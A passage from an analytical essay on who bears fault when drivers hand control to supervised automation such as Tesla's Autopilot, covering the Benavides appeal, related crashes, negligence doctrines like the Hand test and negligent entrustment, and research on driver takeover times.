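Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). On 9 July 2026, the Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation filed briefs supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also filed in support that day. The three states asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to reduce the punitive damages. The court had not ruled by then.

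Tesla's side relies heavily on *Banner* to attack the punitive award. In that case, a Florida appeal court found that similar evidence about similar technology fell short of the standard for punitive damages, and federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned whether the estate could add a claim, whereas the *Benavides* jury had heard a full trial. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that Banner's estate asked to add its claim only after the exchange of evidence had ended, so the appeal court had a substantial record.

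Tesla appears to have the stronger argument here if the evidence really was much the same, but the cases did differ. Banner's car had recorded his handover ten seconds before a truck crossed his path, while Tesla's system had logged a long history of strikeouts for McGee. That history could justify assigning Tesla a share of the fault even if its conduct came nowhere near manslaughter.

The other dispute is whether the cap on punitive damages depends on Tesla's share of fault. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The plaintiffs and Bloom used the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which puts the cap at $387 million and would make the punitive award legal. Using only Tesla's share would lower the cap to about $127.7 million, and the award would be too high.

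Tesla's supporters cite *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2023), in which a jury found a tobacco company half responsible for a $300,000 loss and awarded $16 million in punitive damages. Florida's Supreme Court compared the $16 million with the company's $150,000 share of the loss, which helps Tesla. Using the full loss instead would have made little difference in *Coates*, because the punitive award was more than fifty times even that amount, but in *Benavides* the choice determines whether the award exceeds the cap.

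In the Chamber's example, a company 1 per cent at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages, which makes using the full figure look odd. One could reply that punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and a company can behave very badly even if someone else behaved worse. Still, the cap is meant to keep punishment in proportion to compensation, and Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation.

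Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of compensation Tesla owes. The possible results are far apart:

| If the appeal court | Tesla owes |
|---|---|
| Upholds the whole judgment | $242.6 million |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Limits punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| Removes punitive damages only | $42.6 million |
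| Finds that Tesla isn't liable | Nothing |

Only the last of these, a new trial, would reopen the jury's 67/33 division. Tesla asked for one partly because the jury had heard about other accidents, public statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and the company's handling of the crash data. Electrek reports that in October 2025, after the verdict, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations because a researcher had recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

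### The house in Katy

McGee never pressed the accelerator by more than 20 per cent. In a more recent case, the driver pressed it all the way down.

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and went through the front wall of a house. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room, and injured her son-in-law, Justin Barbour. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* that the driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was engaged. The office found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction and said Butler was not intoxicated.

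In July, the NTSB found that Butler had fully pressed the accelerator and that this "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Autopilot could still have been on, because an override doesn't turn it off. Knowing that it was on therefore doesn't show whether Butler or Autopilot was controlling the speed.

The finding also leaves open why he pressed the pedal. A driver who floors the accelerator on purpose has overridden the system's speed control and should bear most of the blame for the speed. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may have been trying to take over and stop the car, perhaps because of something it had just done. That mistake might still be careless, but a court would need to know what the car was doing in the seconds before and whether the system had given the driver a reason to intervene quickly.

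According to Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says*, prosecutors have charged Butler with manslaughter. Avila's daughter and son-in-law had already sued both Butler and Tesla, less than a week after the crash, for more than $1 million plus punitive damages. By July 2026 neither case had produced a decision on fault. A conviction wouldn't settle Tesla's share of the fault, because the criminal court would decide only Butler's guilt. In the civil case, the family must connect the crash to the design of the driver assistance, and a fully pressed accelerator is stronger evidence for Tesla than McGee's use of the pedal was.

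### Cruise control and autopilots

Long before Autopilot, a few people blamed simpler machines. In 1969, Milton Packin appealed a speeding ticket in New Jersey, arguing that his cruise control was responsible for the speed. The judge in *State v. Packin* disagreed. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* reports his view that a motorist who leaves the speed to a machine is still driving and is just as responsible for what the car does.

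Twenty years earlier, in *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal court in Ohio considered a mid-air collision involving a government plane on autopilot. It held that the people in charge of a plane under "robot control" still had to keep a proper lookout. American aviation rules today likewise hold pilots legally responsible for a plane while its software is flying it.

Defendants could rightly cite both cases against a driver like McGee, because switching on a machine didn't end Packin's duty to obey the speed limit or the pilot's duty to look out for other planes. The same applies to Banner, whose cruise control was holding a speed he had chosen.

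But the cases don't show that the human is the only one responsible. Packin was contesting a ticket, so there was no injury to compensate and no manufacturer in court. In *Brouse* the issue was whether the government was liable for its own plane, and the lookout rule didn't require the court to compare a pilot's fault with an autopilot maker's. Quartz adds that Packin's case was easy because he had switched on the device and set its speed. His responsibility matched his control, but a driver using Autosteer hasn't chosen how it recognises a trailer or what it does at the end of a road. The *Benavides* verdict is therefore compatible with the older rulings, since the jury held both the driver and Tesla responsible.

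### Cases that never reached a verdict

Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver in that crash had been drinking. Tesla has settled many of the other cases, including one with the family of a driver named Huang just before trial. Huang had been playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier.

Tesla has continued to settle since losing *Benavides*. In 2023, Johna Story got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around an accident caused by sun glare. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced driver assistance system, struck and killed her. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). A trial could have tested how much a driver should have to compensate for cameras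 that glare can blind, especially if the same glare is in the driver's eyes.

Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that Tesla settled a case in September 2026 over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. His Model S had hit a fire truck on a California motorway at 70 mph, killing him and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had allowed the case to go to a jury trial, where Musk's claims about Autopilot would have been evidence. The family said Tesla's advertising led Mendoza Martinez to think the car would drive itself, while Tesla said he had ignored its warnings.

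Families who settle get money without waiting years for an appeal, and both sides avoid the risk of an extreme result. But a settlement usually gives no useful information about fault. Even if the amount were public, $10 million could be a small or large share of the loss, depending on how large the loss was. It could also include money paid to avoid bad publicity or a punitive award.

The cases that reach a verdict are also an unusual sample. Tesla went to trial against the family of a driver who had been drinking, and against the victims of a driver who was speeding and searching for his phone. A company has more reason to fight when the driver looks especially bad. If Tesla chose its trials that way, a jury might have given it a larger share of the fault in some of the cases it settled. But in many of those, the injured person was the driver, whose own carelessness would have counted against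 the claim.

Settlements have also prevented a useful comparison between two crashes. Banner switched on Autosteer about ten seconds before he died, while Mendoza Martinez engaged Autopilot about twelve minutes before his crash. Both drivers hit a large vehicle across or in their lane, and both families blamed the system for failing to stop. If juries had decided both cases, the percentages of fault they assigned might have shown whether a recent handover increases a driver's share, or whether jurors care more about what he was doing when the danger appeared.

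## When is it careless to hand control to an AI?

A court can ask whether a person was careless to switch on an automated system when they did, whatever the system did next, because switching it on is the person's own act. None of the verdicts described above depended on that question. A court deciding it would have to draw on older rules that judges made in cases about barges, borrowed cars and people acting in a panic.

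### The barge with nobody aboard

On 4 January 1944, a tug crew in New York harbour removed a line between two rows of barges. The barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from its pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. The bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

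Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave what became the best-known American test of carelessness. Learned Hand, a federal appeal judge, thought no general rule could settle when a bargee had to be aboard. It depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happened (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

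Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P × L must mean the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. Hand noted that the danger from a loose barge varies with the time and place, and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. He also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". But this bargee was away without an excuse during working hours in a busy wartime harbour, and Hand held that he should have been aboard.

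The barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because a bargee could have called for the pumps. It recovered in full for the collision damage, since a bargee couldn't have prevented the breakaway.

### A tired driver, forty minutes from home

Suppose a driver is struggling to stay awake late at night. She is 40 minutes from home and five minutes from a rest area, and her car has supervised automation. For illustration, assume that 100,000 such trips would lead to 40 serious crashes if the drivers carried on by themselves and 20 if they switched on the system. If they napped at the rest area first, the remaining 35 minutes would lead to one. Each crash costs $1 million, and the stop costs the driver $25 worth of her time.

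| What she does | Crashes per 100,000 trips | Expected crash cost | Including the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives home | 40 | $400 | $400 |
| Hands over and continues home | 20 | $200 | $200 |
| Drives to the rest area and naps | 6 | $60 | $85 |
| Hands over until the rest area, then naps | 3.5 | $35 | $60 |

Handing over for the whole trip is better than driving on, since it halves the risk and costs her nothing, but that comparison alone doesn't excuse her choice. It is still careless under the Hand test because, for another $25, she could have used the system only as far as the rest area and cut the expected crash cost by $165.

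On these figures, continuing home would be reasonable if the system cut crashes to four per 100,000 trips, a fifth of the assumed rate. It would also be barely reasonable if the only rest area were 35 minutes away, because stopping would then save her only $24.

Assuming that the system halves the risk may be generous, because a driver with less to do may fall asleep sooner. In *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving*, Weast (2025), a scientist at an American road safety institute, warns drowsy drivers not to rely on partial automation. Weast cites research that being awake for 24 hours impairs people about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.10 per cent, which is over the limit in most states. Loud music and open windows barely help, but a short nap can. The case for stopping therefore doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

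### Lending a car to the wrong person

A handover also resembles lending someone a car. Under the rule on negligent entrustment, a person who gives a dangerous thing to someone he knows is unfit to use it can be liable for the harm that follows.

Anderson (2004) applied the rule for the Supreme Court of Tennessee in *Jasmine A. Ali v. Eric N. Fisher, et al*. Thomas Scheve went away for Thanksgiving and left his car with a co-worker, Eric Fisher, who had promised not to drive it while "messed up". Four days later Fisher, whose blood alcohol was more than twice the legal limit, ran a red light at over 100 mph and hit Jasmine Ali. The jury put 20 per cent of the fault on Scheve and 80 per cent on Fisher. The trial judge then made Scheve liable for all of Ali's $500,000 in compensation, but the higher courts restored the split, so he owed $100,000.

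Anderson reasoned that lending the car and driving it badly were separate wrongs. The lender commits his wrong when he gives up control, so a court should judge him as of that time. This reasoning applies well to automated systems. If a driver switches on a system in thick fog, knowing that it can't handle fog, she has been careless before it makes any mistake, and its later mistakes don't remove her share of the fault.

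The comparison is weaker in other respects. Scheve was out of town, whereas a driver who hands control to a supervised system stays in the seat and has to keep watching. Fisher could also be made to pay his own 80 per cent, but a machine can't pay, so its share has to fall on its maker. The maker usually knows far more than the driver about what the system can't do.

Tennessee requires the lender to have known that the borrower was unfit. Section 308 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the Colorado Bar Association quotes, also covers a lender who "should know". A driver who never opened the manual might escape liability under Tennessee's rule, but she could still be liable in ordinary negligence if a reasonable driver would have found out that the AI was unfit.

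### When there is no time to think

Courts make allowances for people who have to act in a sudden emergency. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), an armed robber got into a New York taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked hard and jumped out, and the taxi rolled onto the pavement, where it injured a mother and her two children. The court held that the driver hadn't been negligent. Someone who panics and hands control to a working system should have an easier case, because the taxi driver left no one in control.

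Section 296 of the *Restatement* treats the emergency as one factor in judging whether a choice was reasonable, but a sensible reaction doesn't excuse earlier carelessness that caused the emergency. Some states no longer give juries a separate instruction on emergencies, because the ordinary negligence standard already takes the circumstances into account. Colorado's Supreme Court dropped the instruction in 2013.

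The doctrine is much less useful to a maker. It allows for fear and haste, which don't affect software, and the engineers who decided how the system should respond to a stopped truck had plenty of time to think. The maker can still argue that stopping was physically impossible for any system, but that argument doesn't rely on the doctrine.

### Four handovers

Suppose a driver reading messages at 108 km/h looks up, sees a stopped truck and presses the button to hand control to the AI. Under section 296, the emergency doesn't excuse the reading that caused it. Negligent entrustment doesn't describe her fault well, because the system may be fit to drive but she has given it too little time.

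Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with a similar handover. The insurer of a self-driving car pays for accidents that the car causes while driving itself, without proof of fault. But under section 3(2), headed *Contributory negligence etc* (2021), the person in charge of the car gets nothing from the insurer if the accident was "wholly due" to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that wasn't appropriate.

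"Wholly" is a strict requirement, so if the car could have braked and didn't, she should still have a claim, reduced for her own fault. Goudkamp shows in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that this reduction is awkward to apply, because the Act requires courts to use whatever reduction would apply if she had sued someone other than the insurer or owner, but doesn't identify that person. He suggests this person may be an imaginary human who drove as the car did.

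Another driver might press the button because she rightly thinks the machine can brake sooner than she can, yet hit the truck harder because the machine's response time is added to her own. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the machine takes half a second to respond and she takes 1.5 seconds. Suppose she first notices the truck three seconds before impact. If she brakes herself, braking starts after 1.5 seconds and the car hits the truck at about 16 metres a second. If she takes the same 1.5 seconds to press the button, braking starts after two seconds and the car hits the truck at about 22 metres a second, with almost 80 per cent more energy.

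So the machine's speed helps only if it is already in control when the danger appears, or if it can brake in an emergency without a handover. A driver who knows her reactions are slow could sensibly switch it on while the motorway is clear, and keep watching. If it then fails to detect a truck, her decision was still reasonable given what she knew. The Hand test could eventually count against drivers who don't hand over, since it is hard to justify skipping a precaution that reliably prevents crashes and imposes no burden.

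Someone having a heart attack may have no better option than to hand control to the AI. If she passes out without warning, she generally isn't negligent. In *Cohen v. Petty* (1933), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a driver who had never fainted before wasn't liable for the crash that happened when he fainted. But if her doctor had told her not to drive, she was careless to set off.

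Negligent entrustment gives the wrong answer when a driver who is about to lose consciousness hands control to a system that needs her supervision. The system is unfit to drive without her, and she may know it. But under the rule, only the recipient's fitness counts, and it matters more here that nobody in the car was fitter to drive. The Hand test handles this case better because it compares the options she had.

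The entrustment rule works best against a driver who knowingly uses a system outside its operating conditions. Jeremy Banner used Autosteer on a road with cross-traffic, despite Tesla's instructions. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the truck's speed as about 11 mph, close to the faster of the two speeds considered earlier. At that speed, it was probably too late for Banner or the car to stop once the truck was in his lane. His best chance was to notice the truck rolling past its stop sign, and Tesla hadn't designed Autosteer for roads where that could happen.

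### Should the system refuse control?

The agency blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and Banner's inattention, but it also found that Tesla had contributed by failing to limit the system to suitable conditions. Federal law keeps the agency's conclusions about cause out of damages trials, but a jury could still have asked for itself why the car accepted control in those conditions.

After an earlier Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB urged NHTSA to develop a way to verify that makers of supervised systems restrict them to the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA (2020) declined. It said that the conditions involved too many variables, including speed, weather, light and traffic, and that supervised systems rely on an attentive driver to manage them. It also said that a single method for checking every system would be complex and potentially impractical.

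That is a reasonable objection to using one test for everything, but it isn't a reason for a car not to check what kind of road it is on. Supervised systems could already do this, according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), and NHTSA's own letter mentioned systems that work only on mapped roads. The unsupervised Mercedes system described earlier also has to stay within limits on speed, light and weather.

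Under the Hand test, a maker that already has the maps and location data would struggle to argue that a road check is a heavy burden. The main drawback is that the system becomes less useful, including to careful drivers who would have supervised it well on other roads. NHTSA later became stricter, opening a defect investigation into Autopilot in 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autosteer's controls might not prevent misuse.

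The driver's condition is harder to deal with. In 2023 Tesla introduced a warning for drivers who seem sleepy, which *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks* (Morris, 2023) describes as optional. Two years later the cars began suggesting that drivers hand control to Full Self-Driving (FSD). Drivers who drifted between lanes saw the message "Let FSD assist so you can stay focused", according to MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025). Futurism reported that the car also recommends the system when it detects a driver falling asleep.

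Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, was concerned that the car was recommending the system just when the driver might be unable to supervise it. She asked Tesla to explain how this fitted with its own manuals, which require an attentive driver at all times.

The entrustment rule may work better here against the maker than against the driver. Section 390 of the *Restatement* covers someone who supplies a thing to a person he has reason to know will probably use it dangerously, and a car that has just detected drowsiness has a record of that reason. A court would have to accept that offering a function counts as supplying it, even though Tesla sold the car long before. The driver might also be able to sue. In 2013, the Kansas Supreme Court held that comparative fault doesn't automatically bar a careless borrower from suing the lender.

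Tesla could answer that a sleepy driver is a danger whether or not she gets help. By the table's figures, refusing her would double the risk for as long as she stayed on the road. That is a good argument for accepting control, but a poor one for encouraging her to continue home. A better message would offer to help her as far as the next safe place to stop.

A driving system should consider what will happen if it refuses control. If an alert driver tries to switch it on in conditions it can't handle, refusing leaves the car with someone who can drive. But if the driver is ill or falling asleep, refusing may leave no one able to drive, so it would be better for the system to accept control and bring the car to a stop, even outside its usual conditions, if it can do that more safely than the driver can.

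### Accepting a danger that is already under way

American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers, but someone who takes charge of a helpless person has to use reasonable care from then on. A system that takes over the steering and braking just before a crash looks more like that rescuer than like a bystander, even though its maker could object that it didn't create the danger.

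Hand made the barge's owner share only the damage that a bargee could have prevented. This supports the limit suggested earlier for the two-second handover, when braking could only have softened the crash. A maker whose system carelessly failed to brake should likewise share liability only for the extra injuries that braking would have prevented, and the driver who caused the danger would remain liable for the rest.

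Holding the maker responsible for the whole crash would also encourage it to protect itself commercially by building systems that refuse control whenever a collision looks likely, even when they could make the crash less severe.

Britain's Act goes further in favour of victims. Goudkamp explains that the insurer can be liable even if the car only partly caused the accident, or was driving itself somewhere it couldn't do so safely. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible. He points out that it may be unclear who was driving while control was passing between the person and the car. This uncertainty should matter less often to an injured pedestrian, because one policy has to cover both. It could still matter if the pedestrian can't prove that the human was at fault, or if the claimant is the person who pressed the button.

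### What pressing the button gives up

Soh (2021) argues in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles* that courts have long used "control" in a broad sense. In Soh's account, a party has legal control if it is in a position to determine the risk of harm, whether or not it is steering. Arguments about who was driving at a given moment instead assume that control passes from one party to the other.

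Soh gives the example of *Perre v Apand*, an Australian case in which a company supplied infected seed potatoes for an experiment on one farm, and neighbouring growers then lost the right to sell their crops in Western Australia. The High Court held that the company owed the neighbours a duty of care, partly because it controlled the experiment, even though it hadn't planted the potatoes or made the import rules. Soh also cites an English council that was liable for abuse by foster parents. The council had the power to approve, inspect and remove them, although it didn't run their household.

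On this view, a driver who presses the button gives up the steering but much less of her legal control. Soh concludes that "in some sense, everyone is a driver". The driver has already chosen the road, the speed and the distance to the van ahead. She can still brake afterwards, and if the automation is supervised, she may have a duty to take control back. The maker had influence before she bought the car, when it decided how thoroughly to test the software and where the software could operate.

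A definition in Californian law supports the same conclusion. Advocate Magazine's *Preventing a collision with the future* quotes a statute that defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who caused the technology to engage. A person behind the wheel therefore remains the operator after engaging the technology.

Soh's account fits supervised automation well but unsupervised automation less well, because a driver who switches on an unsupervised system within its operating conditions is allowed to stop watching, and so gives up most of her influence over what happens next. She is still responsible for choosing a suitable time and place to switch it on.

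The bigger difficulty is that knowing everyone had some control isn't enough to set each party's percentage of the fault. Soh accepts that the argument will usually be about shares, and would ask who had the most control over the risk that led to the harm. In the original four-second example, the driver had a lot of control because the van was already stationary when she handed over. If the van had stopped suddenly after the handover, she would have had much less control, and the maker's decisions about braking would matter more.

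## Is it fair to blame a person for not taking control back?

Carmakers usually answer claims about supervised automation by arguing that the driver agreed to watch the road and could override the system at any moment, so she had the last chance to prevent the crash. According to Robertson, they conclude that she is fully responsible.

That conclusion also assumes that whoever had the last chance to avoid the harm should bear the whole loss. Most courts abandoned that idea when they began dividing fault by percentage. The makers' argument still matters, because a jury persuaded by it may assign the driver 90 per cent of the fault instead of 60.

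### Did the driver agree to watch?

In an obvious sense, a driver who switches the system on has agreed to watch the road. The manual told her to, and some cars display a reminder each time she switches it on. George McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, testified that he knew driving safely was still his job. It is reasonable to hold people to a clear condition on a convenience they chose to use.

Robertson replies that makers often undermine the condition themselves. A 2016 Tesla video opened with text saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A Tesla engineer later testified that the company staged the video to show abilities the system didn't have, and that drivers had taken control several times during filming. A buyer who believed the video could easily have mistaken later warnings for a legal formality. Robertson calls this a double bind, because the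 maker encourages the driver to relax and then relies on its disclaimer when she does.

That is a good answer for drivers who believed such claims, but not for someone like McGee, who knew what he was supposed to do. A more general problem is that people may not be able to keep a promise to watch a machine when they rarely have to step in.

Between 2011 and 2013, Google was developing a driver assistance system for highways, and it filmed ordinary employees using the system on their commutes. One man worked on his laptop, a woman put on make-up, and another man slept for 27 minutes at 60 mph. Nobody crashed, but Google dropped the product and focused on cars that don't need a human to watch.

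Robertson connects this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in a 1983 article about industrial plants. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the parts they couldn't automate to an operator who is now less practiced and less involved. Drivers also lose feedback. If someone steering by hand looks away for three seconds, the car may drift, and she learns from the fright not to do it again. If automation keeps the car in its lane, nothing happens, and next time she may look away for longer.

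These findings are a better excuse for some people than for others. The man with the laptop decided to stop watching, but a driver whose mind wanders while her eyes are on the road didn't choose to, and she may not notice it happening. Her agreement to watch would be a fair reason to blame her if she picked up a phone, but it is a much weaker reason to blame her for losing concentration.

The driver's promise may affect how she and the maker share the cost, but it can't reduce what the maker owes to pedestrians and other people on the road, who never agreed to it.

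### Could she have taken over at any moment?

A driver can steer or brake as soon as she decides to, but she needs time to notice the danger and decide.

The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment in which the engineers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton observed 26 people in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph. When asked to take over in ordinary motorway conditions, the participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those who had been doing something else took longer. Nobody was in danger, so the slowest times don't show how long people need in an emergency. But they support Stanton's advice that designers should allow for the full range of drivers instead of the average driver.

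Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent. People were also faster if they weren't holding a device or looking at something else, if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and if the signal was a sound or vibration. Age made no consistent difference. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, the average takeover time across these studies was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

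Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), cautioned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals could be much slower than these averages, and that the people who crash are likely to be among the slowest. They also noted that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

Almost all of these studies used simulators. In 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, the average time was only 1.14 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also left out studies that required people to keep a hand on the wheel, as some supervised systems do. An attentive supervisor may therefore need less than 2.72 seconds, while someone absorbed in her phone may need much more.

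### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

The review of takeover research reports that the time people need to get physically ready to drive varies little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The time before their first deliberate input varies more. In one experiment, younger drivers took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, presumably because dense traffic gave them more to work out. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either case.

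Researchers have often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but one study found that these drivers still poorly understood what was happening around them. Seven seconds may also be too short for slower drivers to stop. In the dense-traffic condition, the standard deviation (a measure of how much people differed) was 1.17 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would take about 5.9 seconds. At 108 km/h, with the braking assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example, that driver would have to start responding eight seconds before impact, and McGee's alert came much later.

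Evidence from real roads is more favourable to the makers in one respect, since drivers often step in without waiting for the system to disengage. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using supervised automation. They studied 6,206 of these in detail, leaving out cases in which the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In almost two-thirds of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged, usually by less than a tenth of a second.

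But the danger often kept growing after drivers took over. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by how fast that distance is shrinking. In 2,031 cases, the car was still getting closer to the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of those, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

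These drivers hadn't necessarily done anything wrong, since it takes time to slow a car down. Even if a data log shows that a driver had control for the last second before a crash, a court shouldn't assume that she could have prevented it in that second.

Unlike someone driving manually, a supervising driver also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Wang and Zhou found that takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in faster than their model of human braking predicted. They also reviewed 323 cases in which a car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of them, the recorded data about the vehicle ahead didn't match what was visible on video. The driver can't see that data, so she may not discover that the car has missed something until it fails to slow down, and by then she has lost some of the time she needed.

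Wang and Zhou's data include only cases in which control changed hands, so they can't show how often drivers fail to react at all. Their results support a limited version of the makers' claim. A driver who is watching can usually intervene, but to prevent a crash she may have to act well before the last moment she could touch the controls.

### Is someone who let go seconds ago better placed?

In some ways, the driver in the original four-second example has less excuse for not taking control back than a driver who had been idle for a long time. She had been steering until she pressed the button, so long boredom can't explain her inattention. If she had been watching the road, she also knew roughly where the other vehicles were.

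But people can be slow to take over even if they were in control recently. In the Southampton experiment, the requests to take over came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, so nobody had been passive for long. Some people still responded very slowly, though they would probably have been faster in an urgent situation.

A small delay can matter a great deal soon after a handover. Robertson cites research that people using Level 1 or Level 2 systems take up to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than people driving manually. The driver in the four-second example had about a second in which to look up, and a delay that long could use up that second. If she needed three seconds to respond instead of 1.5, she would have had to start about 4.6 seconds before impact, before she pressed the button.

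On that assumption, the handover took away her chance to stop. She should be blamed more for handing over control with the van ahead than for failing to take it back. Someone who has just let go probably wouldn't be slowed by the full extra delay, but even an extra half-second would halve the time she had.

A recent handover counts most against the driver when the hazard was visible before she handed over control. If the van stopped suddenly afterward, her memory of the road would have helped little and might have misled her into expecting a clear lane.

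A driver who has been passive for half an hour is more likely to have lost concentration, so it is harder to blame her for any one lapse. But she has also had half an hour to notice that she isn't watching properly and do something about it. If she has spent that time working on her laptop, the length of the journey makes her conduct worse.

### When people don't know what the machine is doing

Even with several minutes to respond, people may fail if they don't understand what the machine is doing. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the autopilot then disengaged and the plane switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling it. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it to keep flying.

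The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

Something similar can happen in a car on a smaller scale. McGee thought his car would stop for a parked vehicle, although a message had warned him that the cruise control wouldn't brake while he was overriding it. He should have paid attention to the message. But a carmaker that lets drivers switch off only part of the automation should expect some of them to lose track of what is still on.

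A driver can make the opposite mistake just after a handover, by looking down while the system is still in standby. She is careless not to check, but the maker could make this error less likely by adding an unmistakable signal that the system has taken over.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, uses the Air France crash to explain her term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. It hadn't yet replaced this plane's sensors.

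Elish also shows how safety rules can produce this result. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the standards leave nobody else to blame, even if few people could have done what the designers expected. A rule for cars could have the same flaw if it required a warning but didn't require that drivers be able to respond to it.

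Robertson worries that juries will make a similar mistake. Jurors know from their own lives what it means to speed or use a phone while driving, so they may blame a driver for doing so even when an attentive driver couldn't have prevented the crash.

Elish points out some limits to her idea. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. For example, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but blame fell on its software because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

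An operator described as a crumple zone may still be at fault. The Air France pilots made a serious error, and McGee did stop watching the road. A court would have to find out how much control a person had, and whether she used it badly, before deciding that she is being used as a crumple zone. The *Benavides* jury blamed both McGee and Tesla.

### Judging the driver and the car together

Robertson thinks courts should treat the driver and the car as a single system when they decide whether a product is defective. Courts shouldn't assume a perfect supervisor, because makers don't sell the technology to such people. Giving control back faster than people can mentally engage is a fault in the system. If many drivers predictably stop watching, the maker has to design for that.

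This approach can also help makers. Robertson quotes an industry observer's example in which 90 per cent of drivers supervise the system well and become 50 per cent safer, while the other 10 per cent supervise it badly and become twice as dangerous. For every 100 crashes without the system, there would be 65 with it, including 20 among the drivers who supervise it badly. The system would cause more crashes than it prevents only if more than a third of drivers supervised it badly. Robertson thinks a court would be unlikely to find a design defect in a system that made driving much safer overall, though it might still find the warnings inadequate.

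But a system that is better than nothing can still be worse than it should be. Suppose a cheap camera would have halved the number of bad supervisors, reducing crashes from 65 to 57.5. The usual test for a design defect is whether the maker could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design, so the maker would still have to explain why it left out the camera.

The more serious limitation of Robertson's approach is that it doesn't determine how much the driver should pay. After finding that the combination of driver and car was unreasonably dangerous, a court still has to compare what each party did. The partnership is also unequal, because the maker designed it and may have data from thousands of drivers, while the driver knows only her own car.

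### Why drivers still deserve some blame

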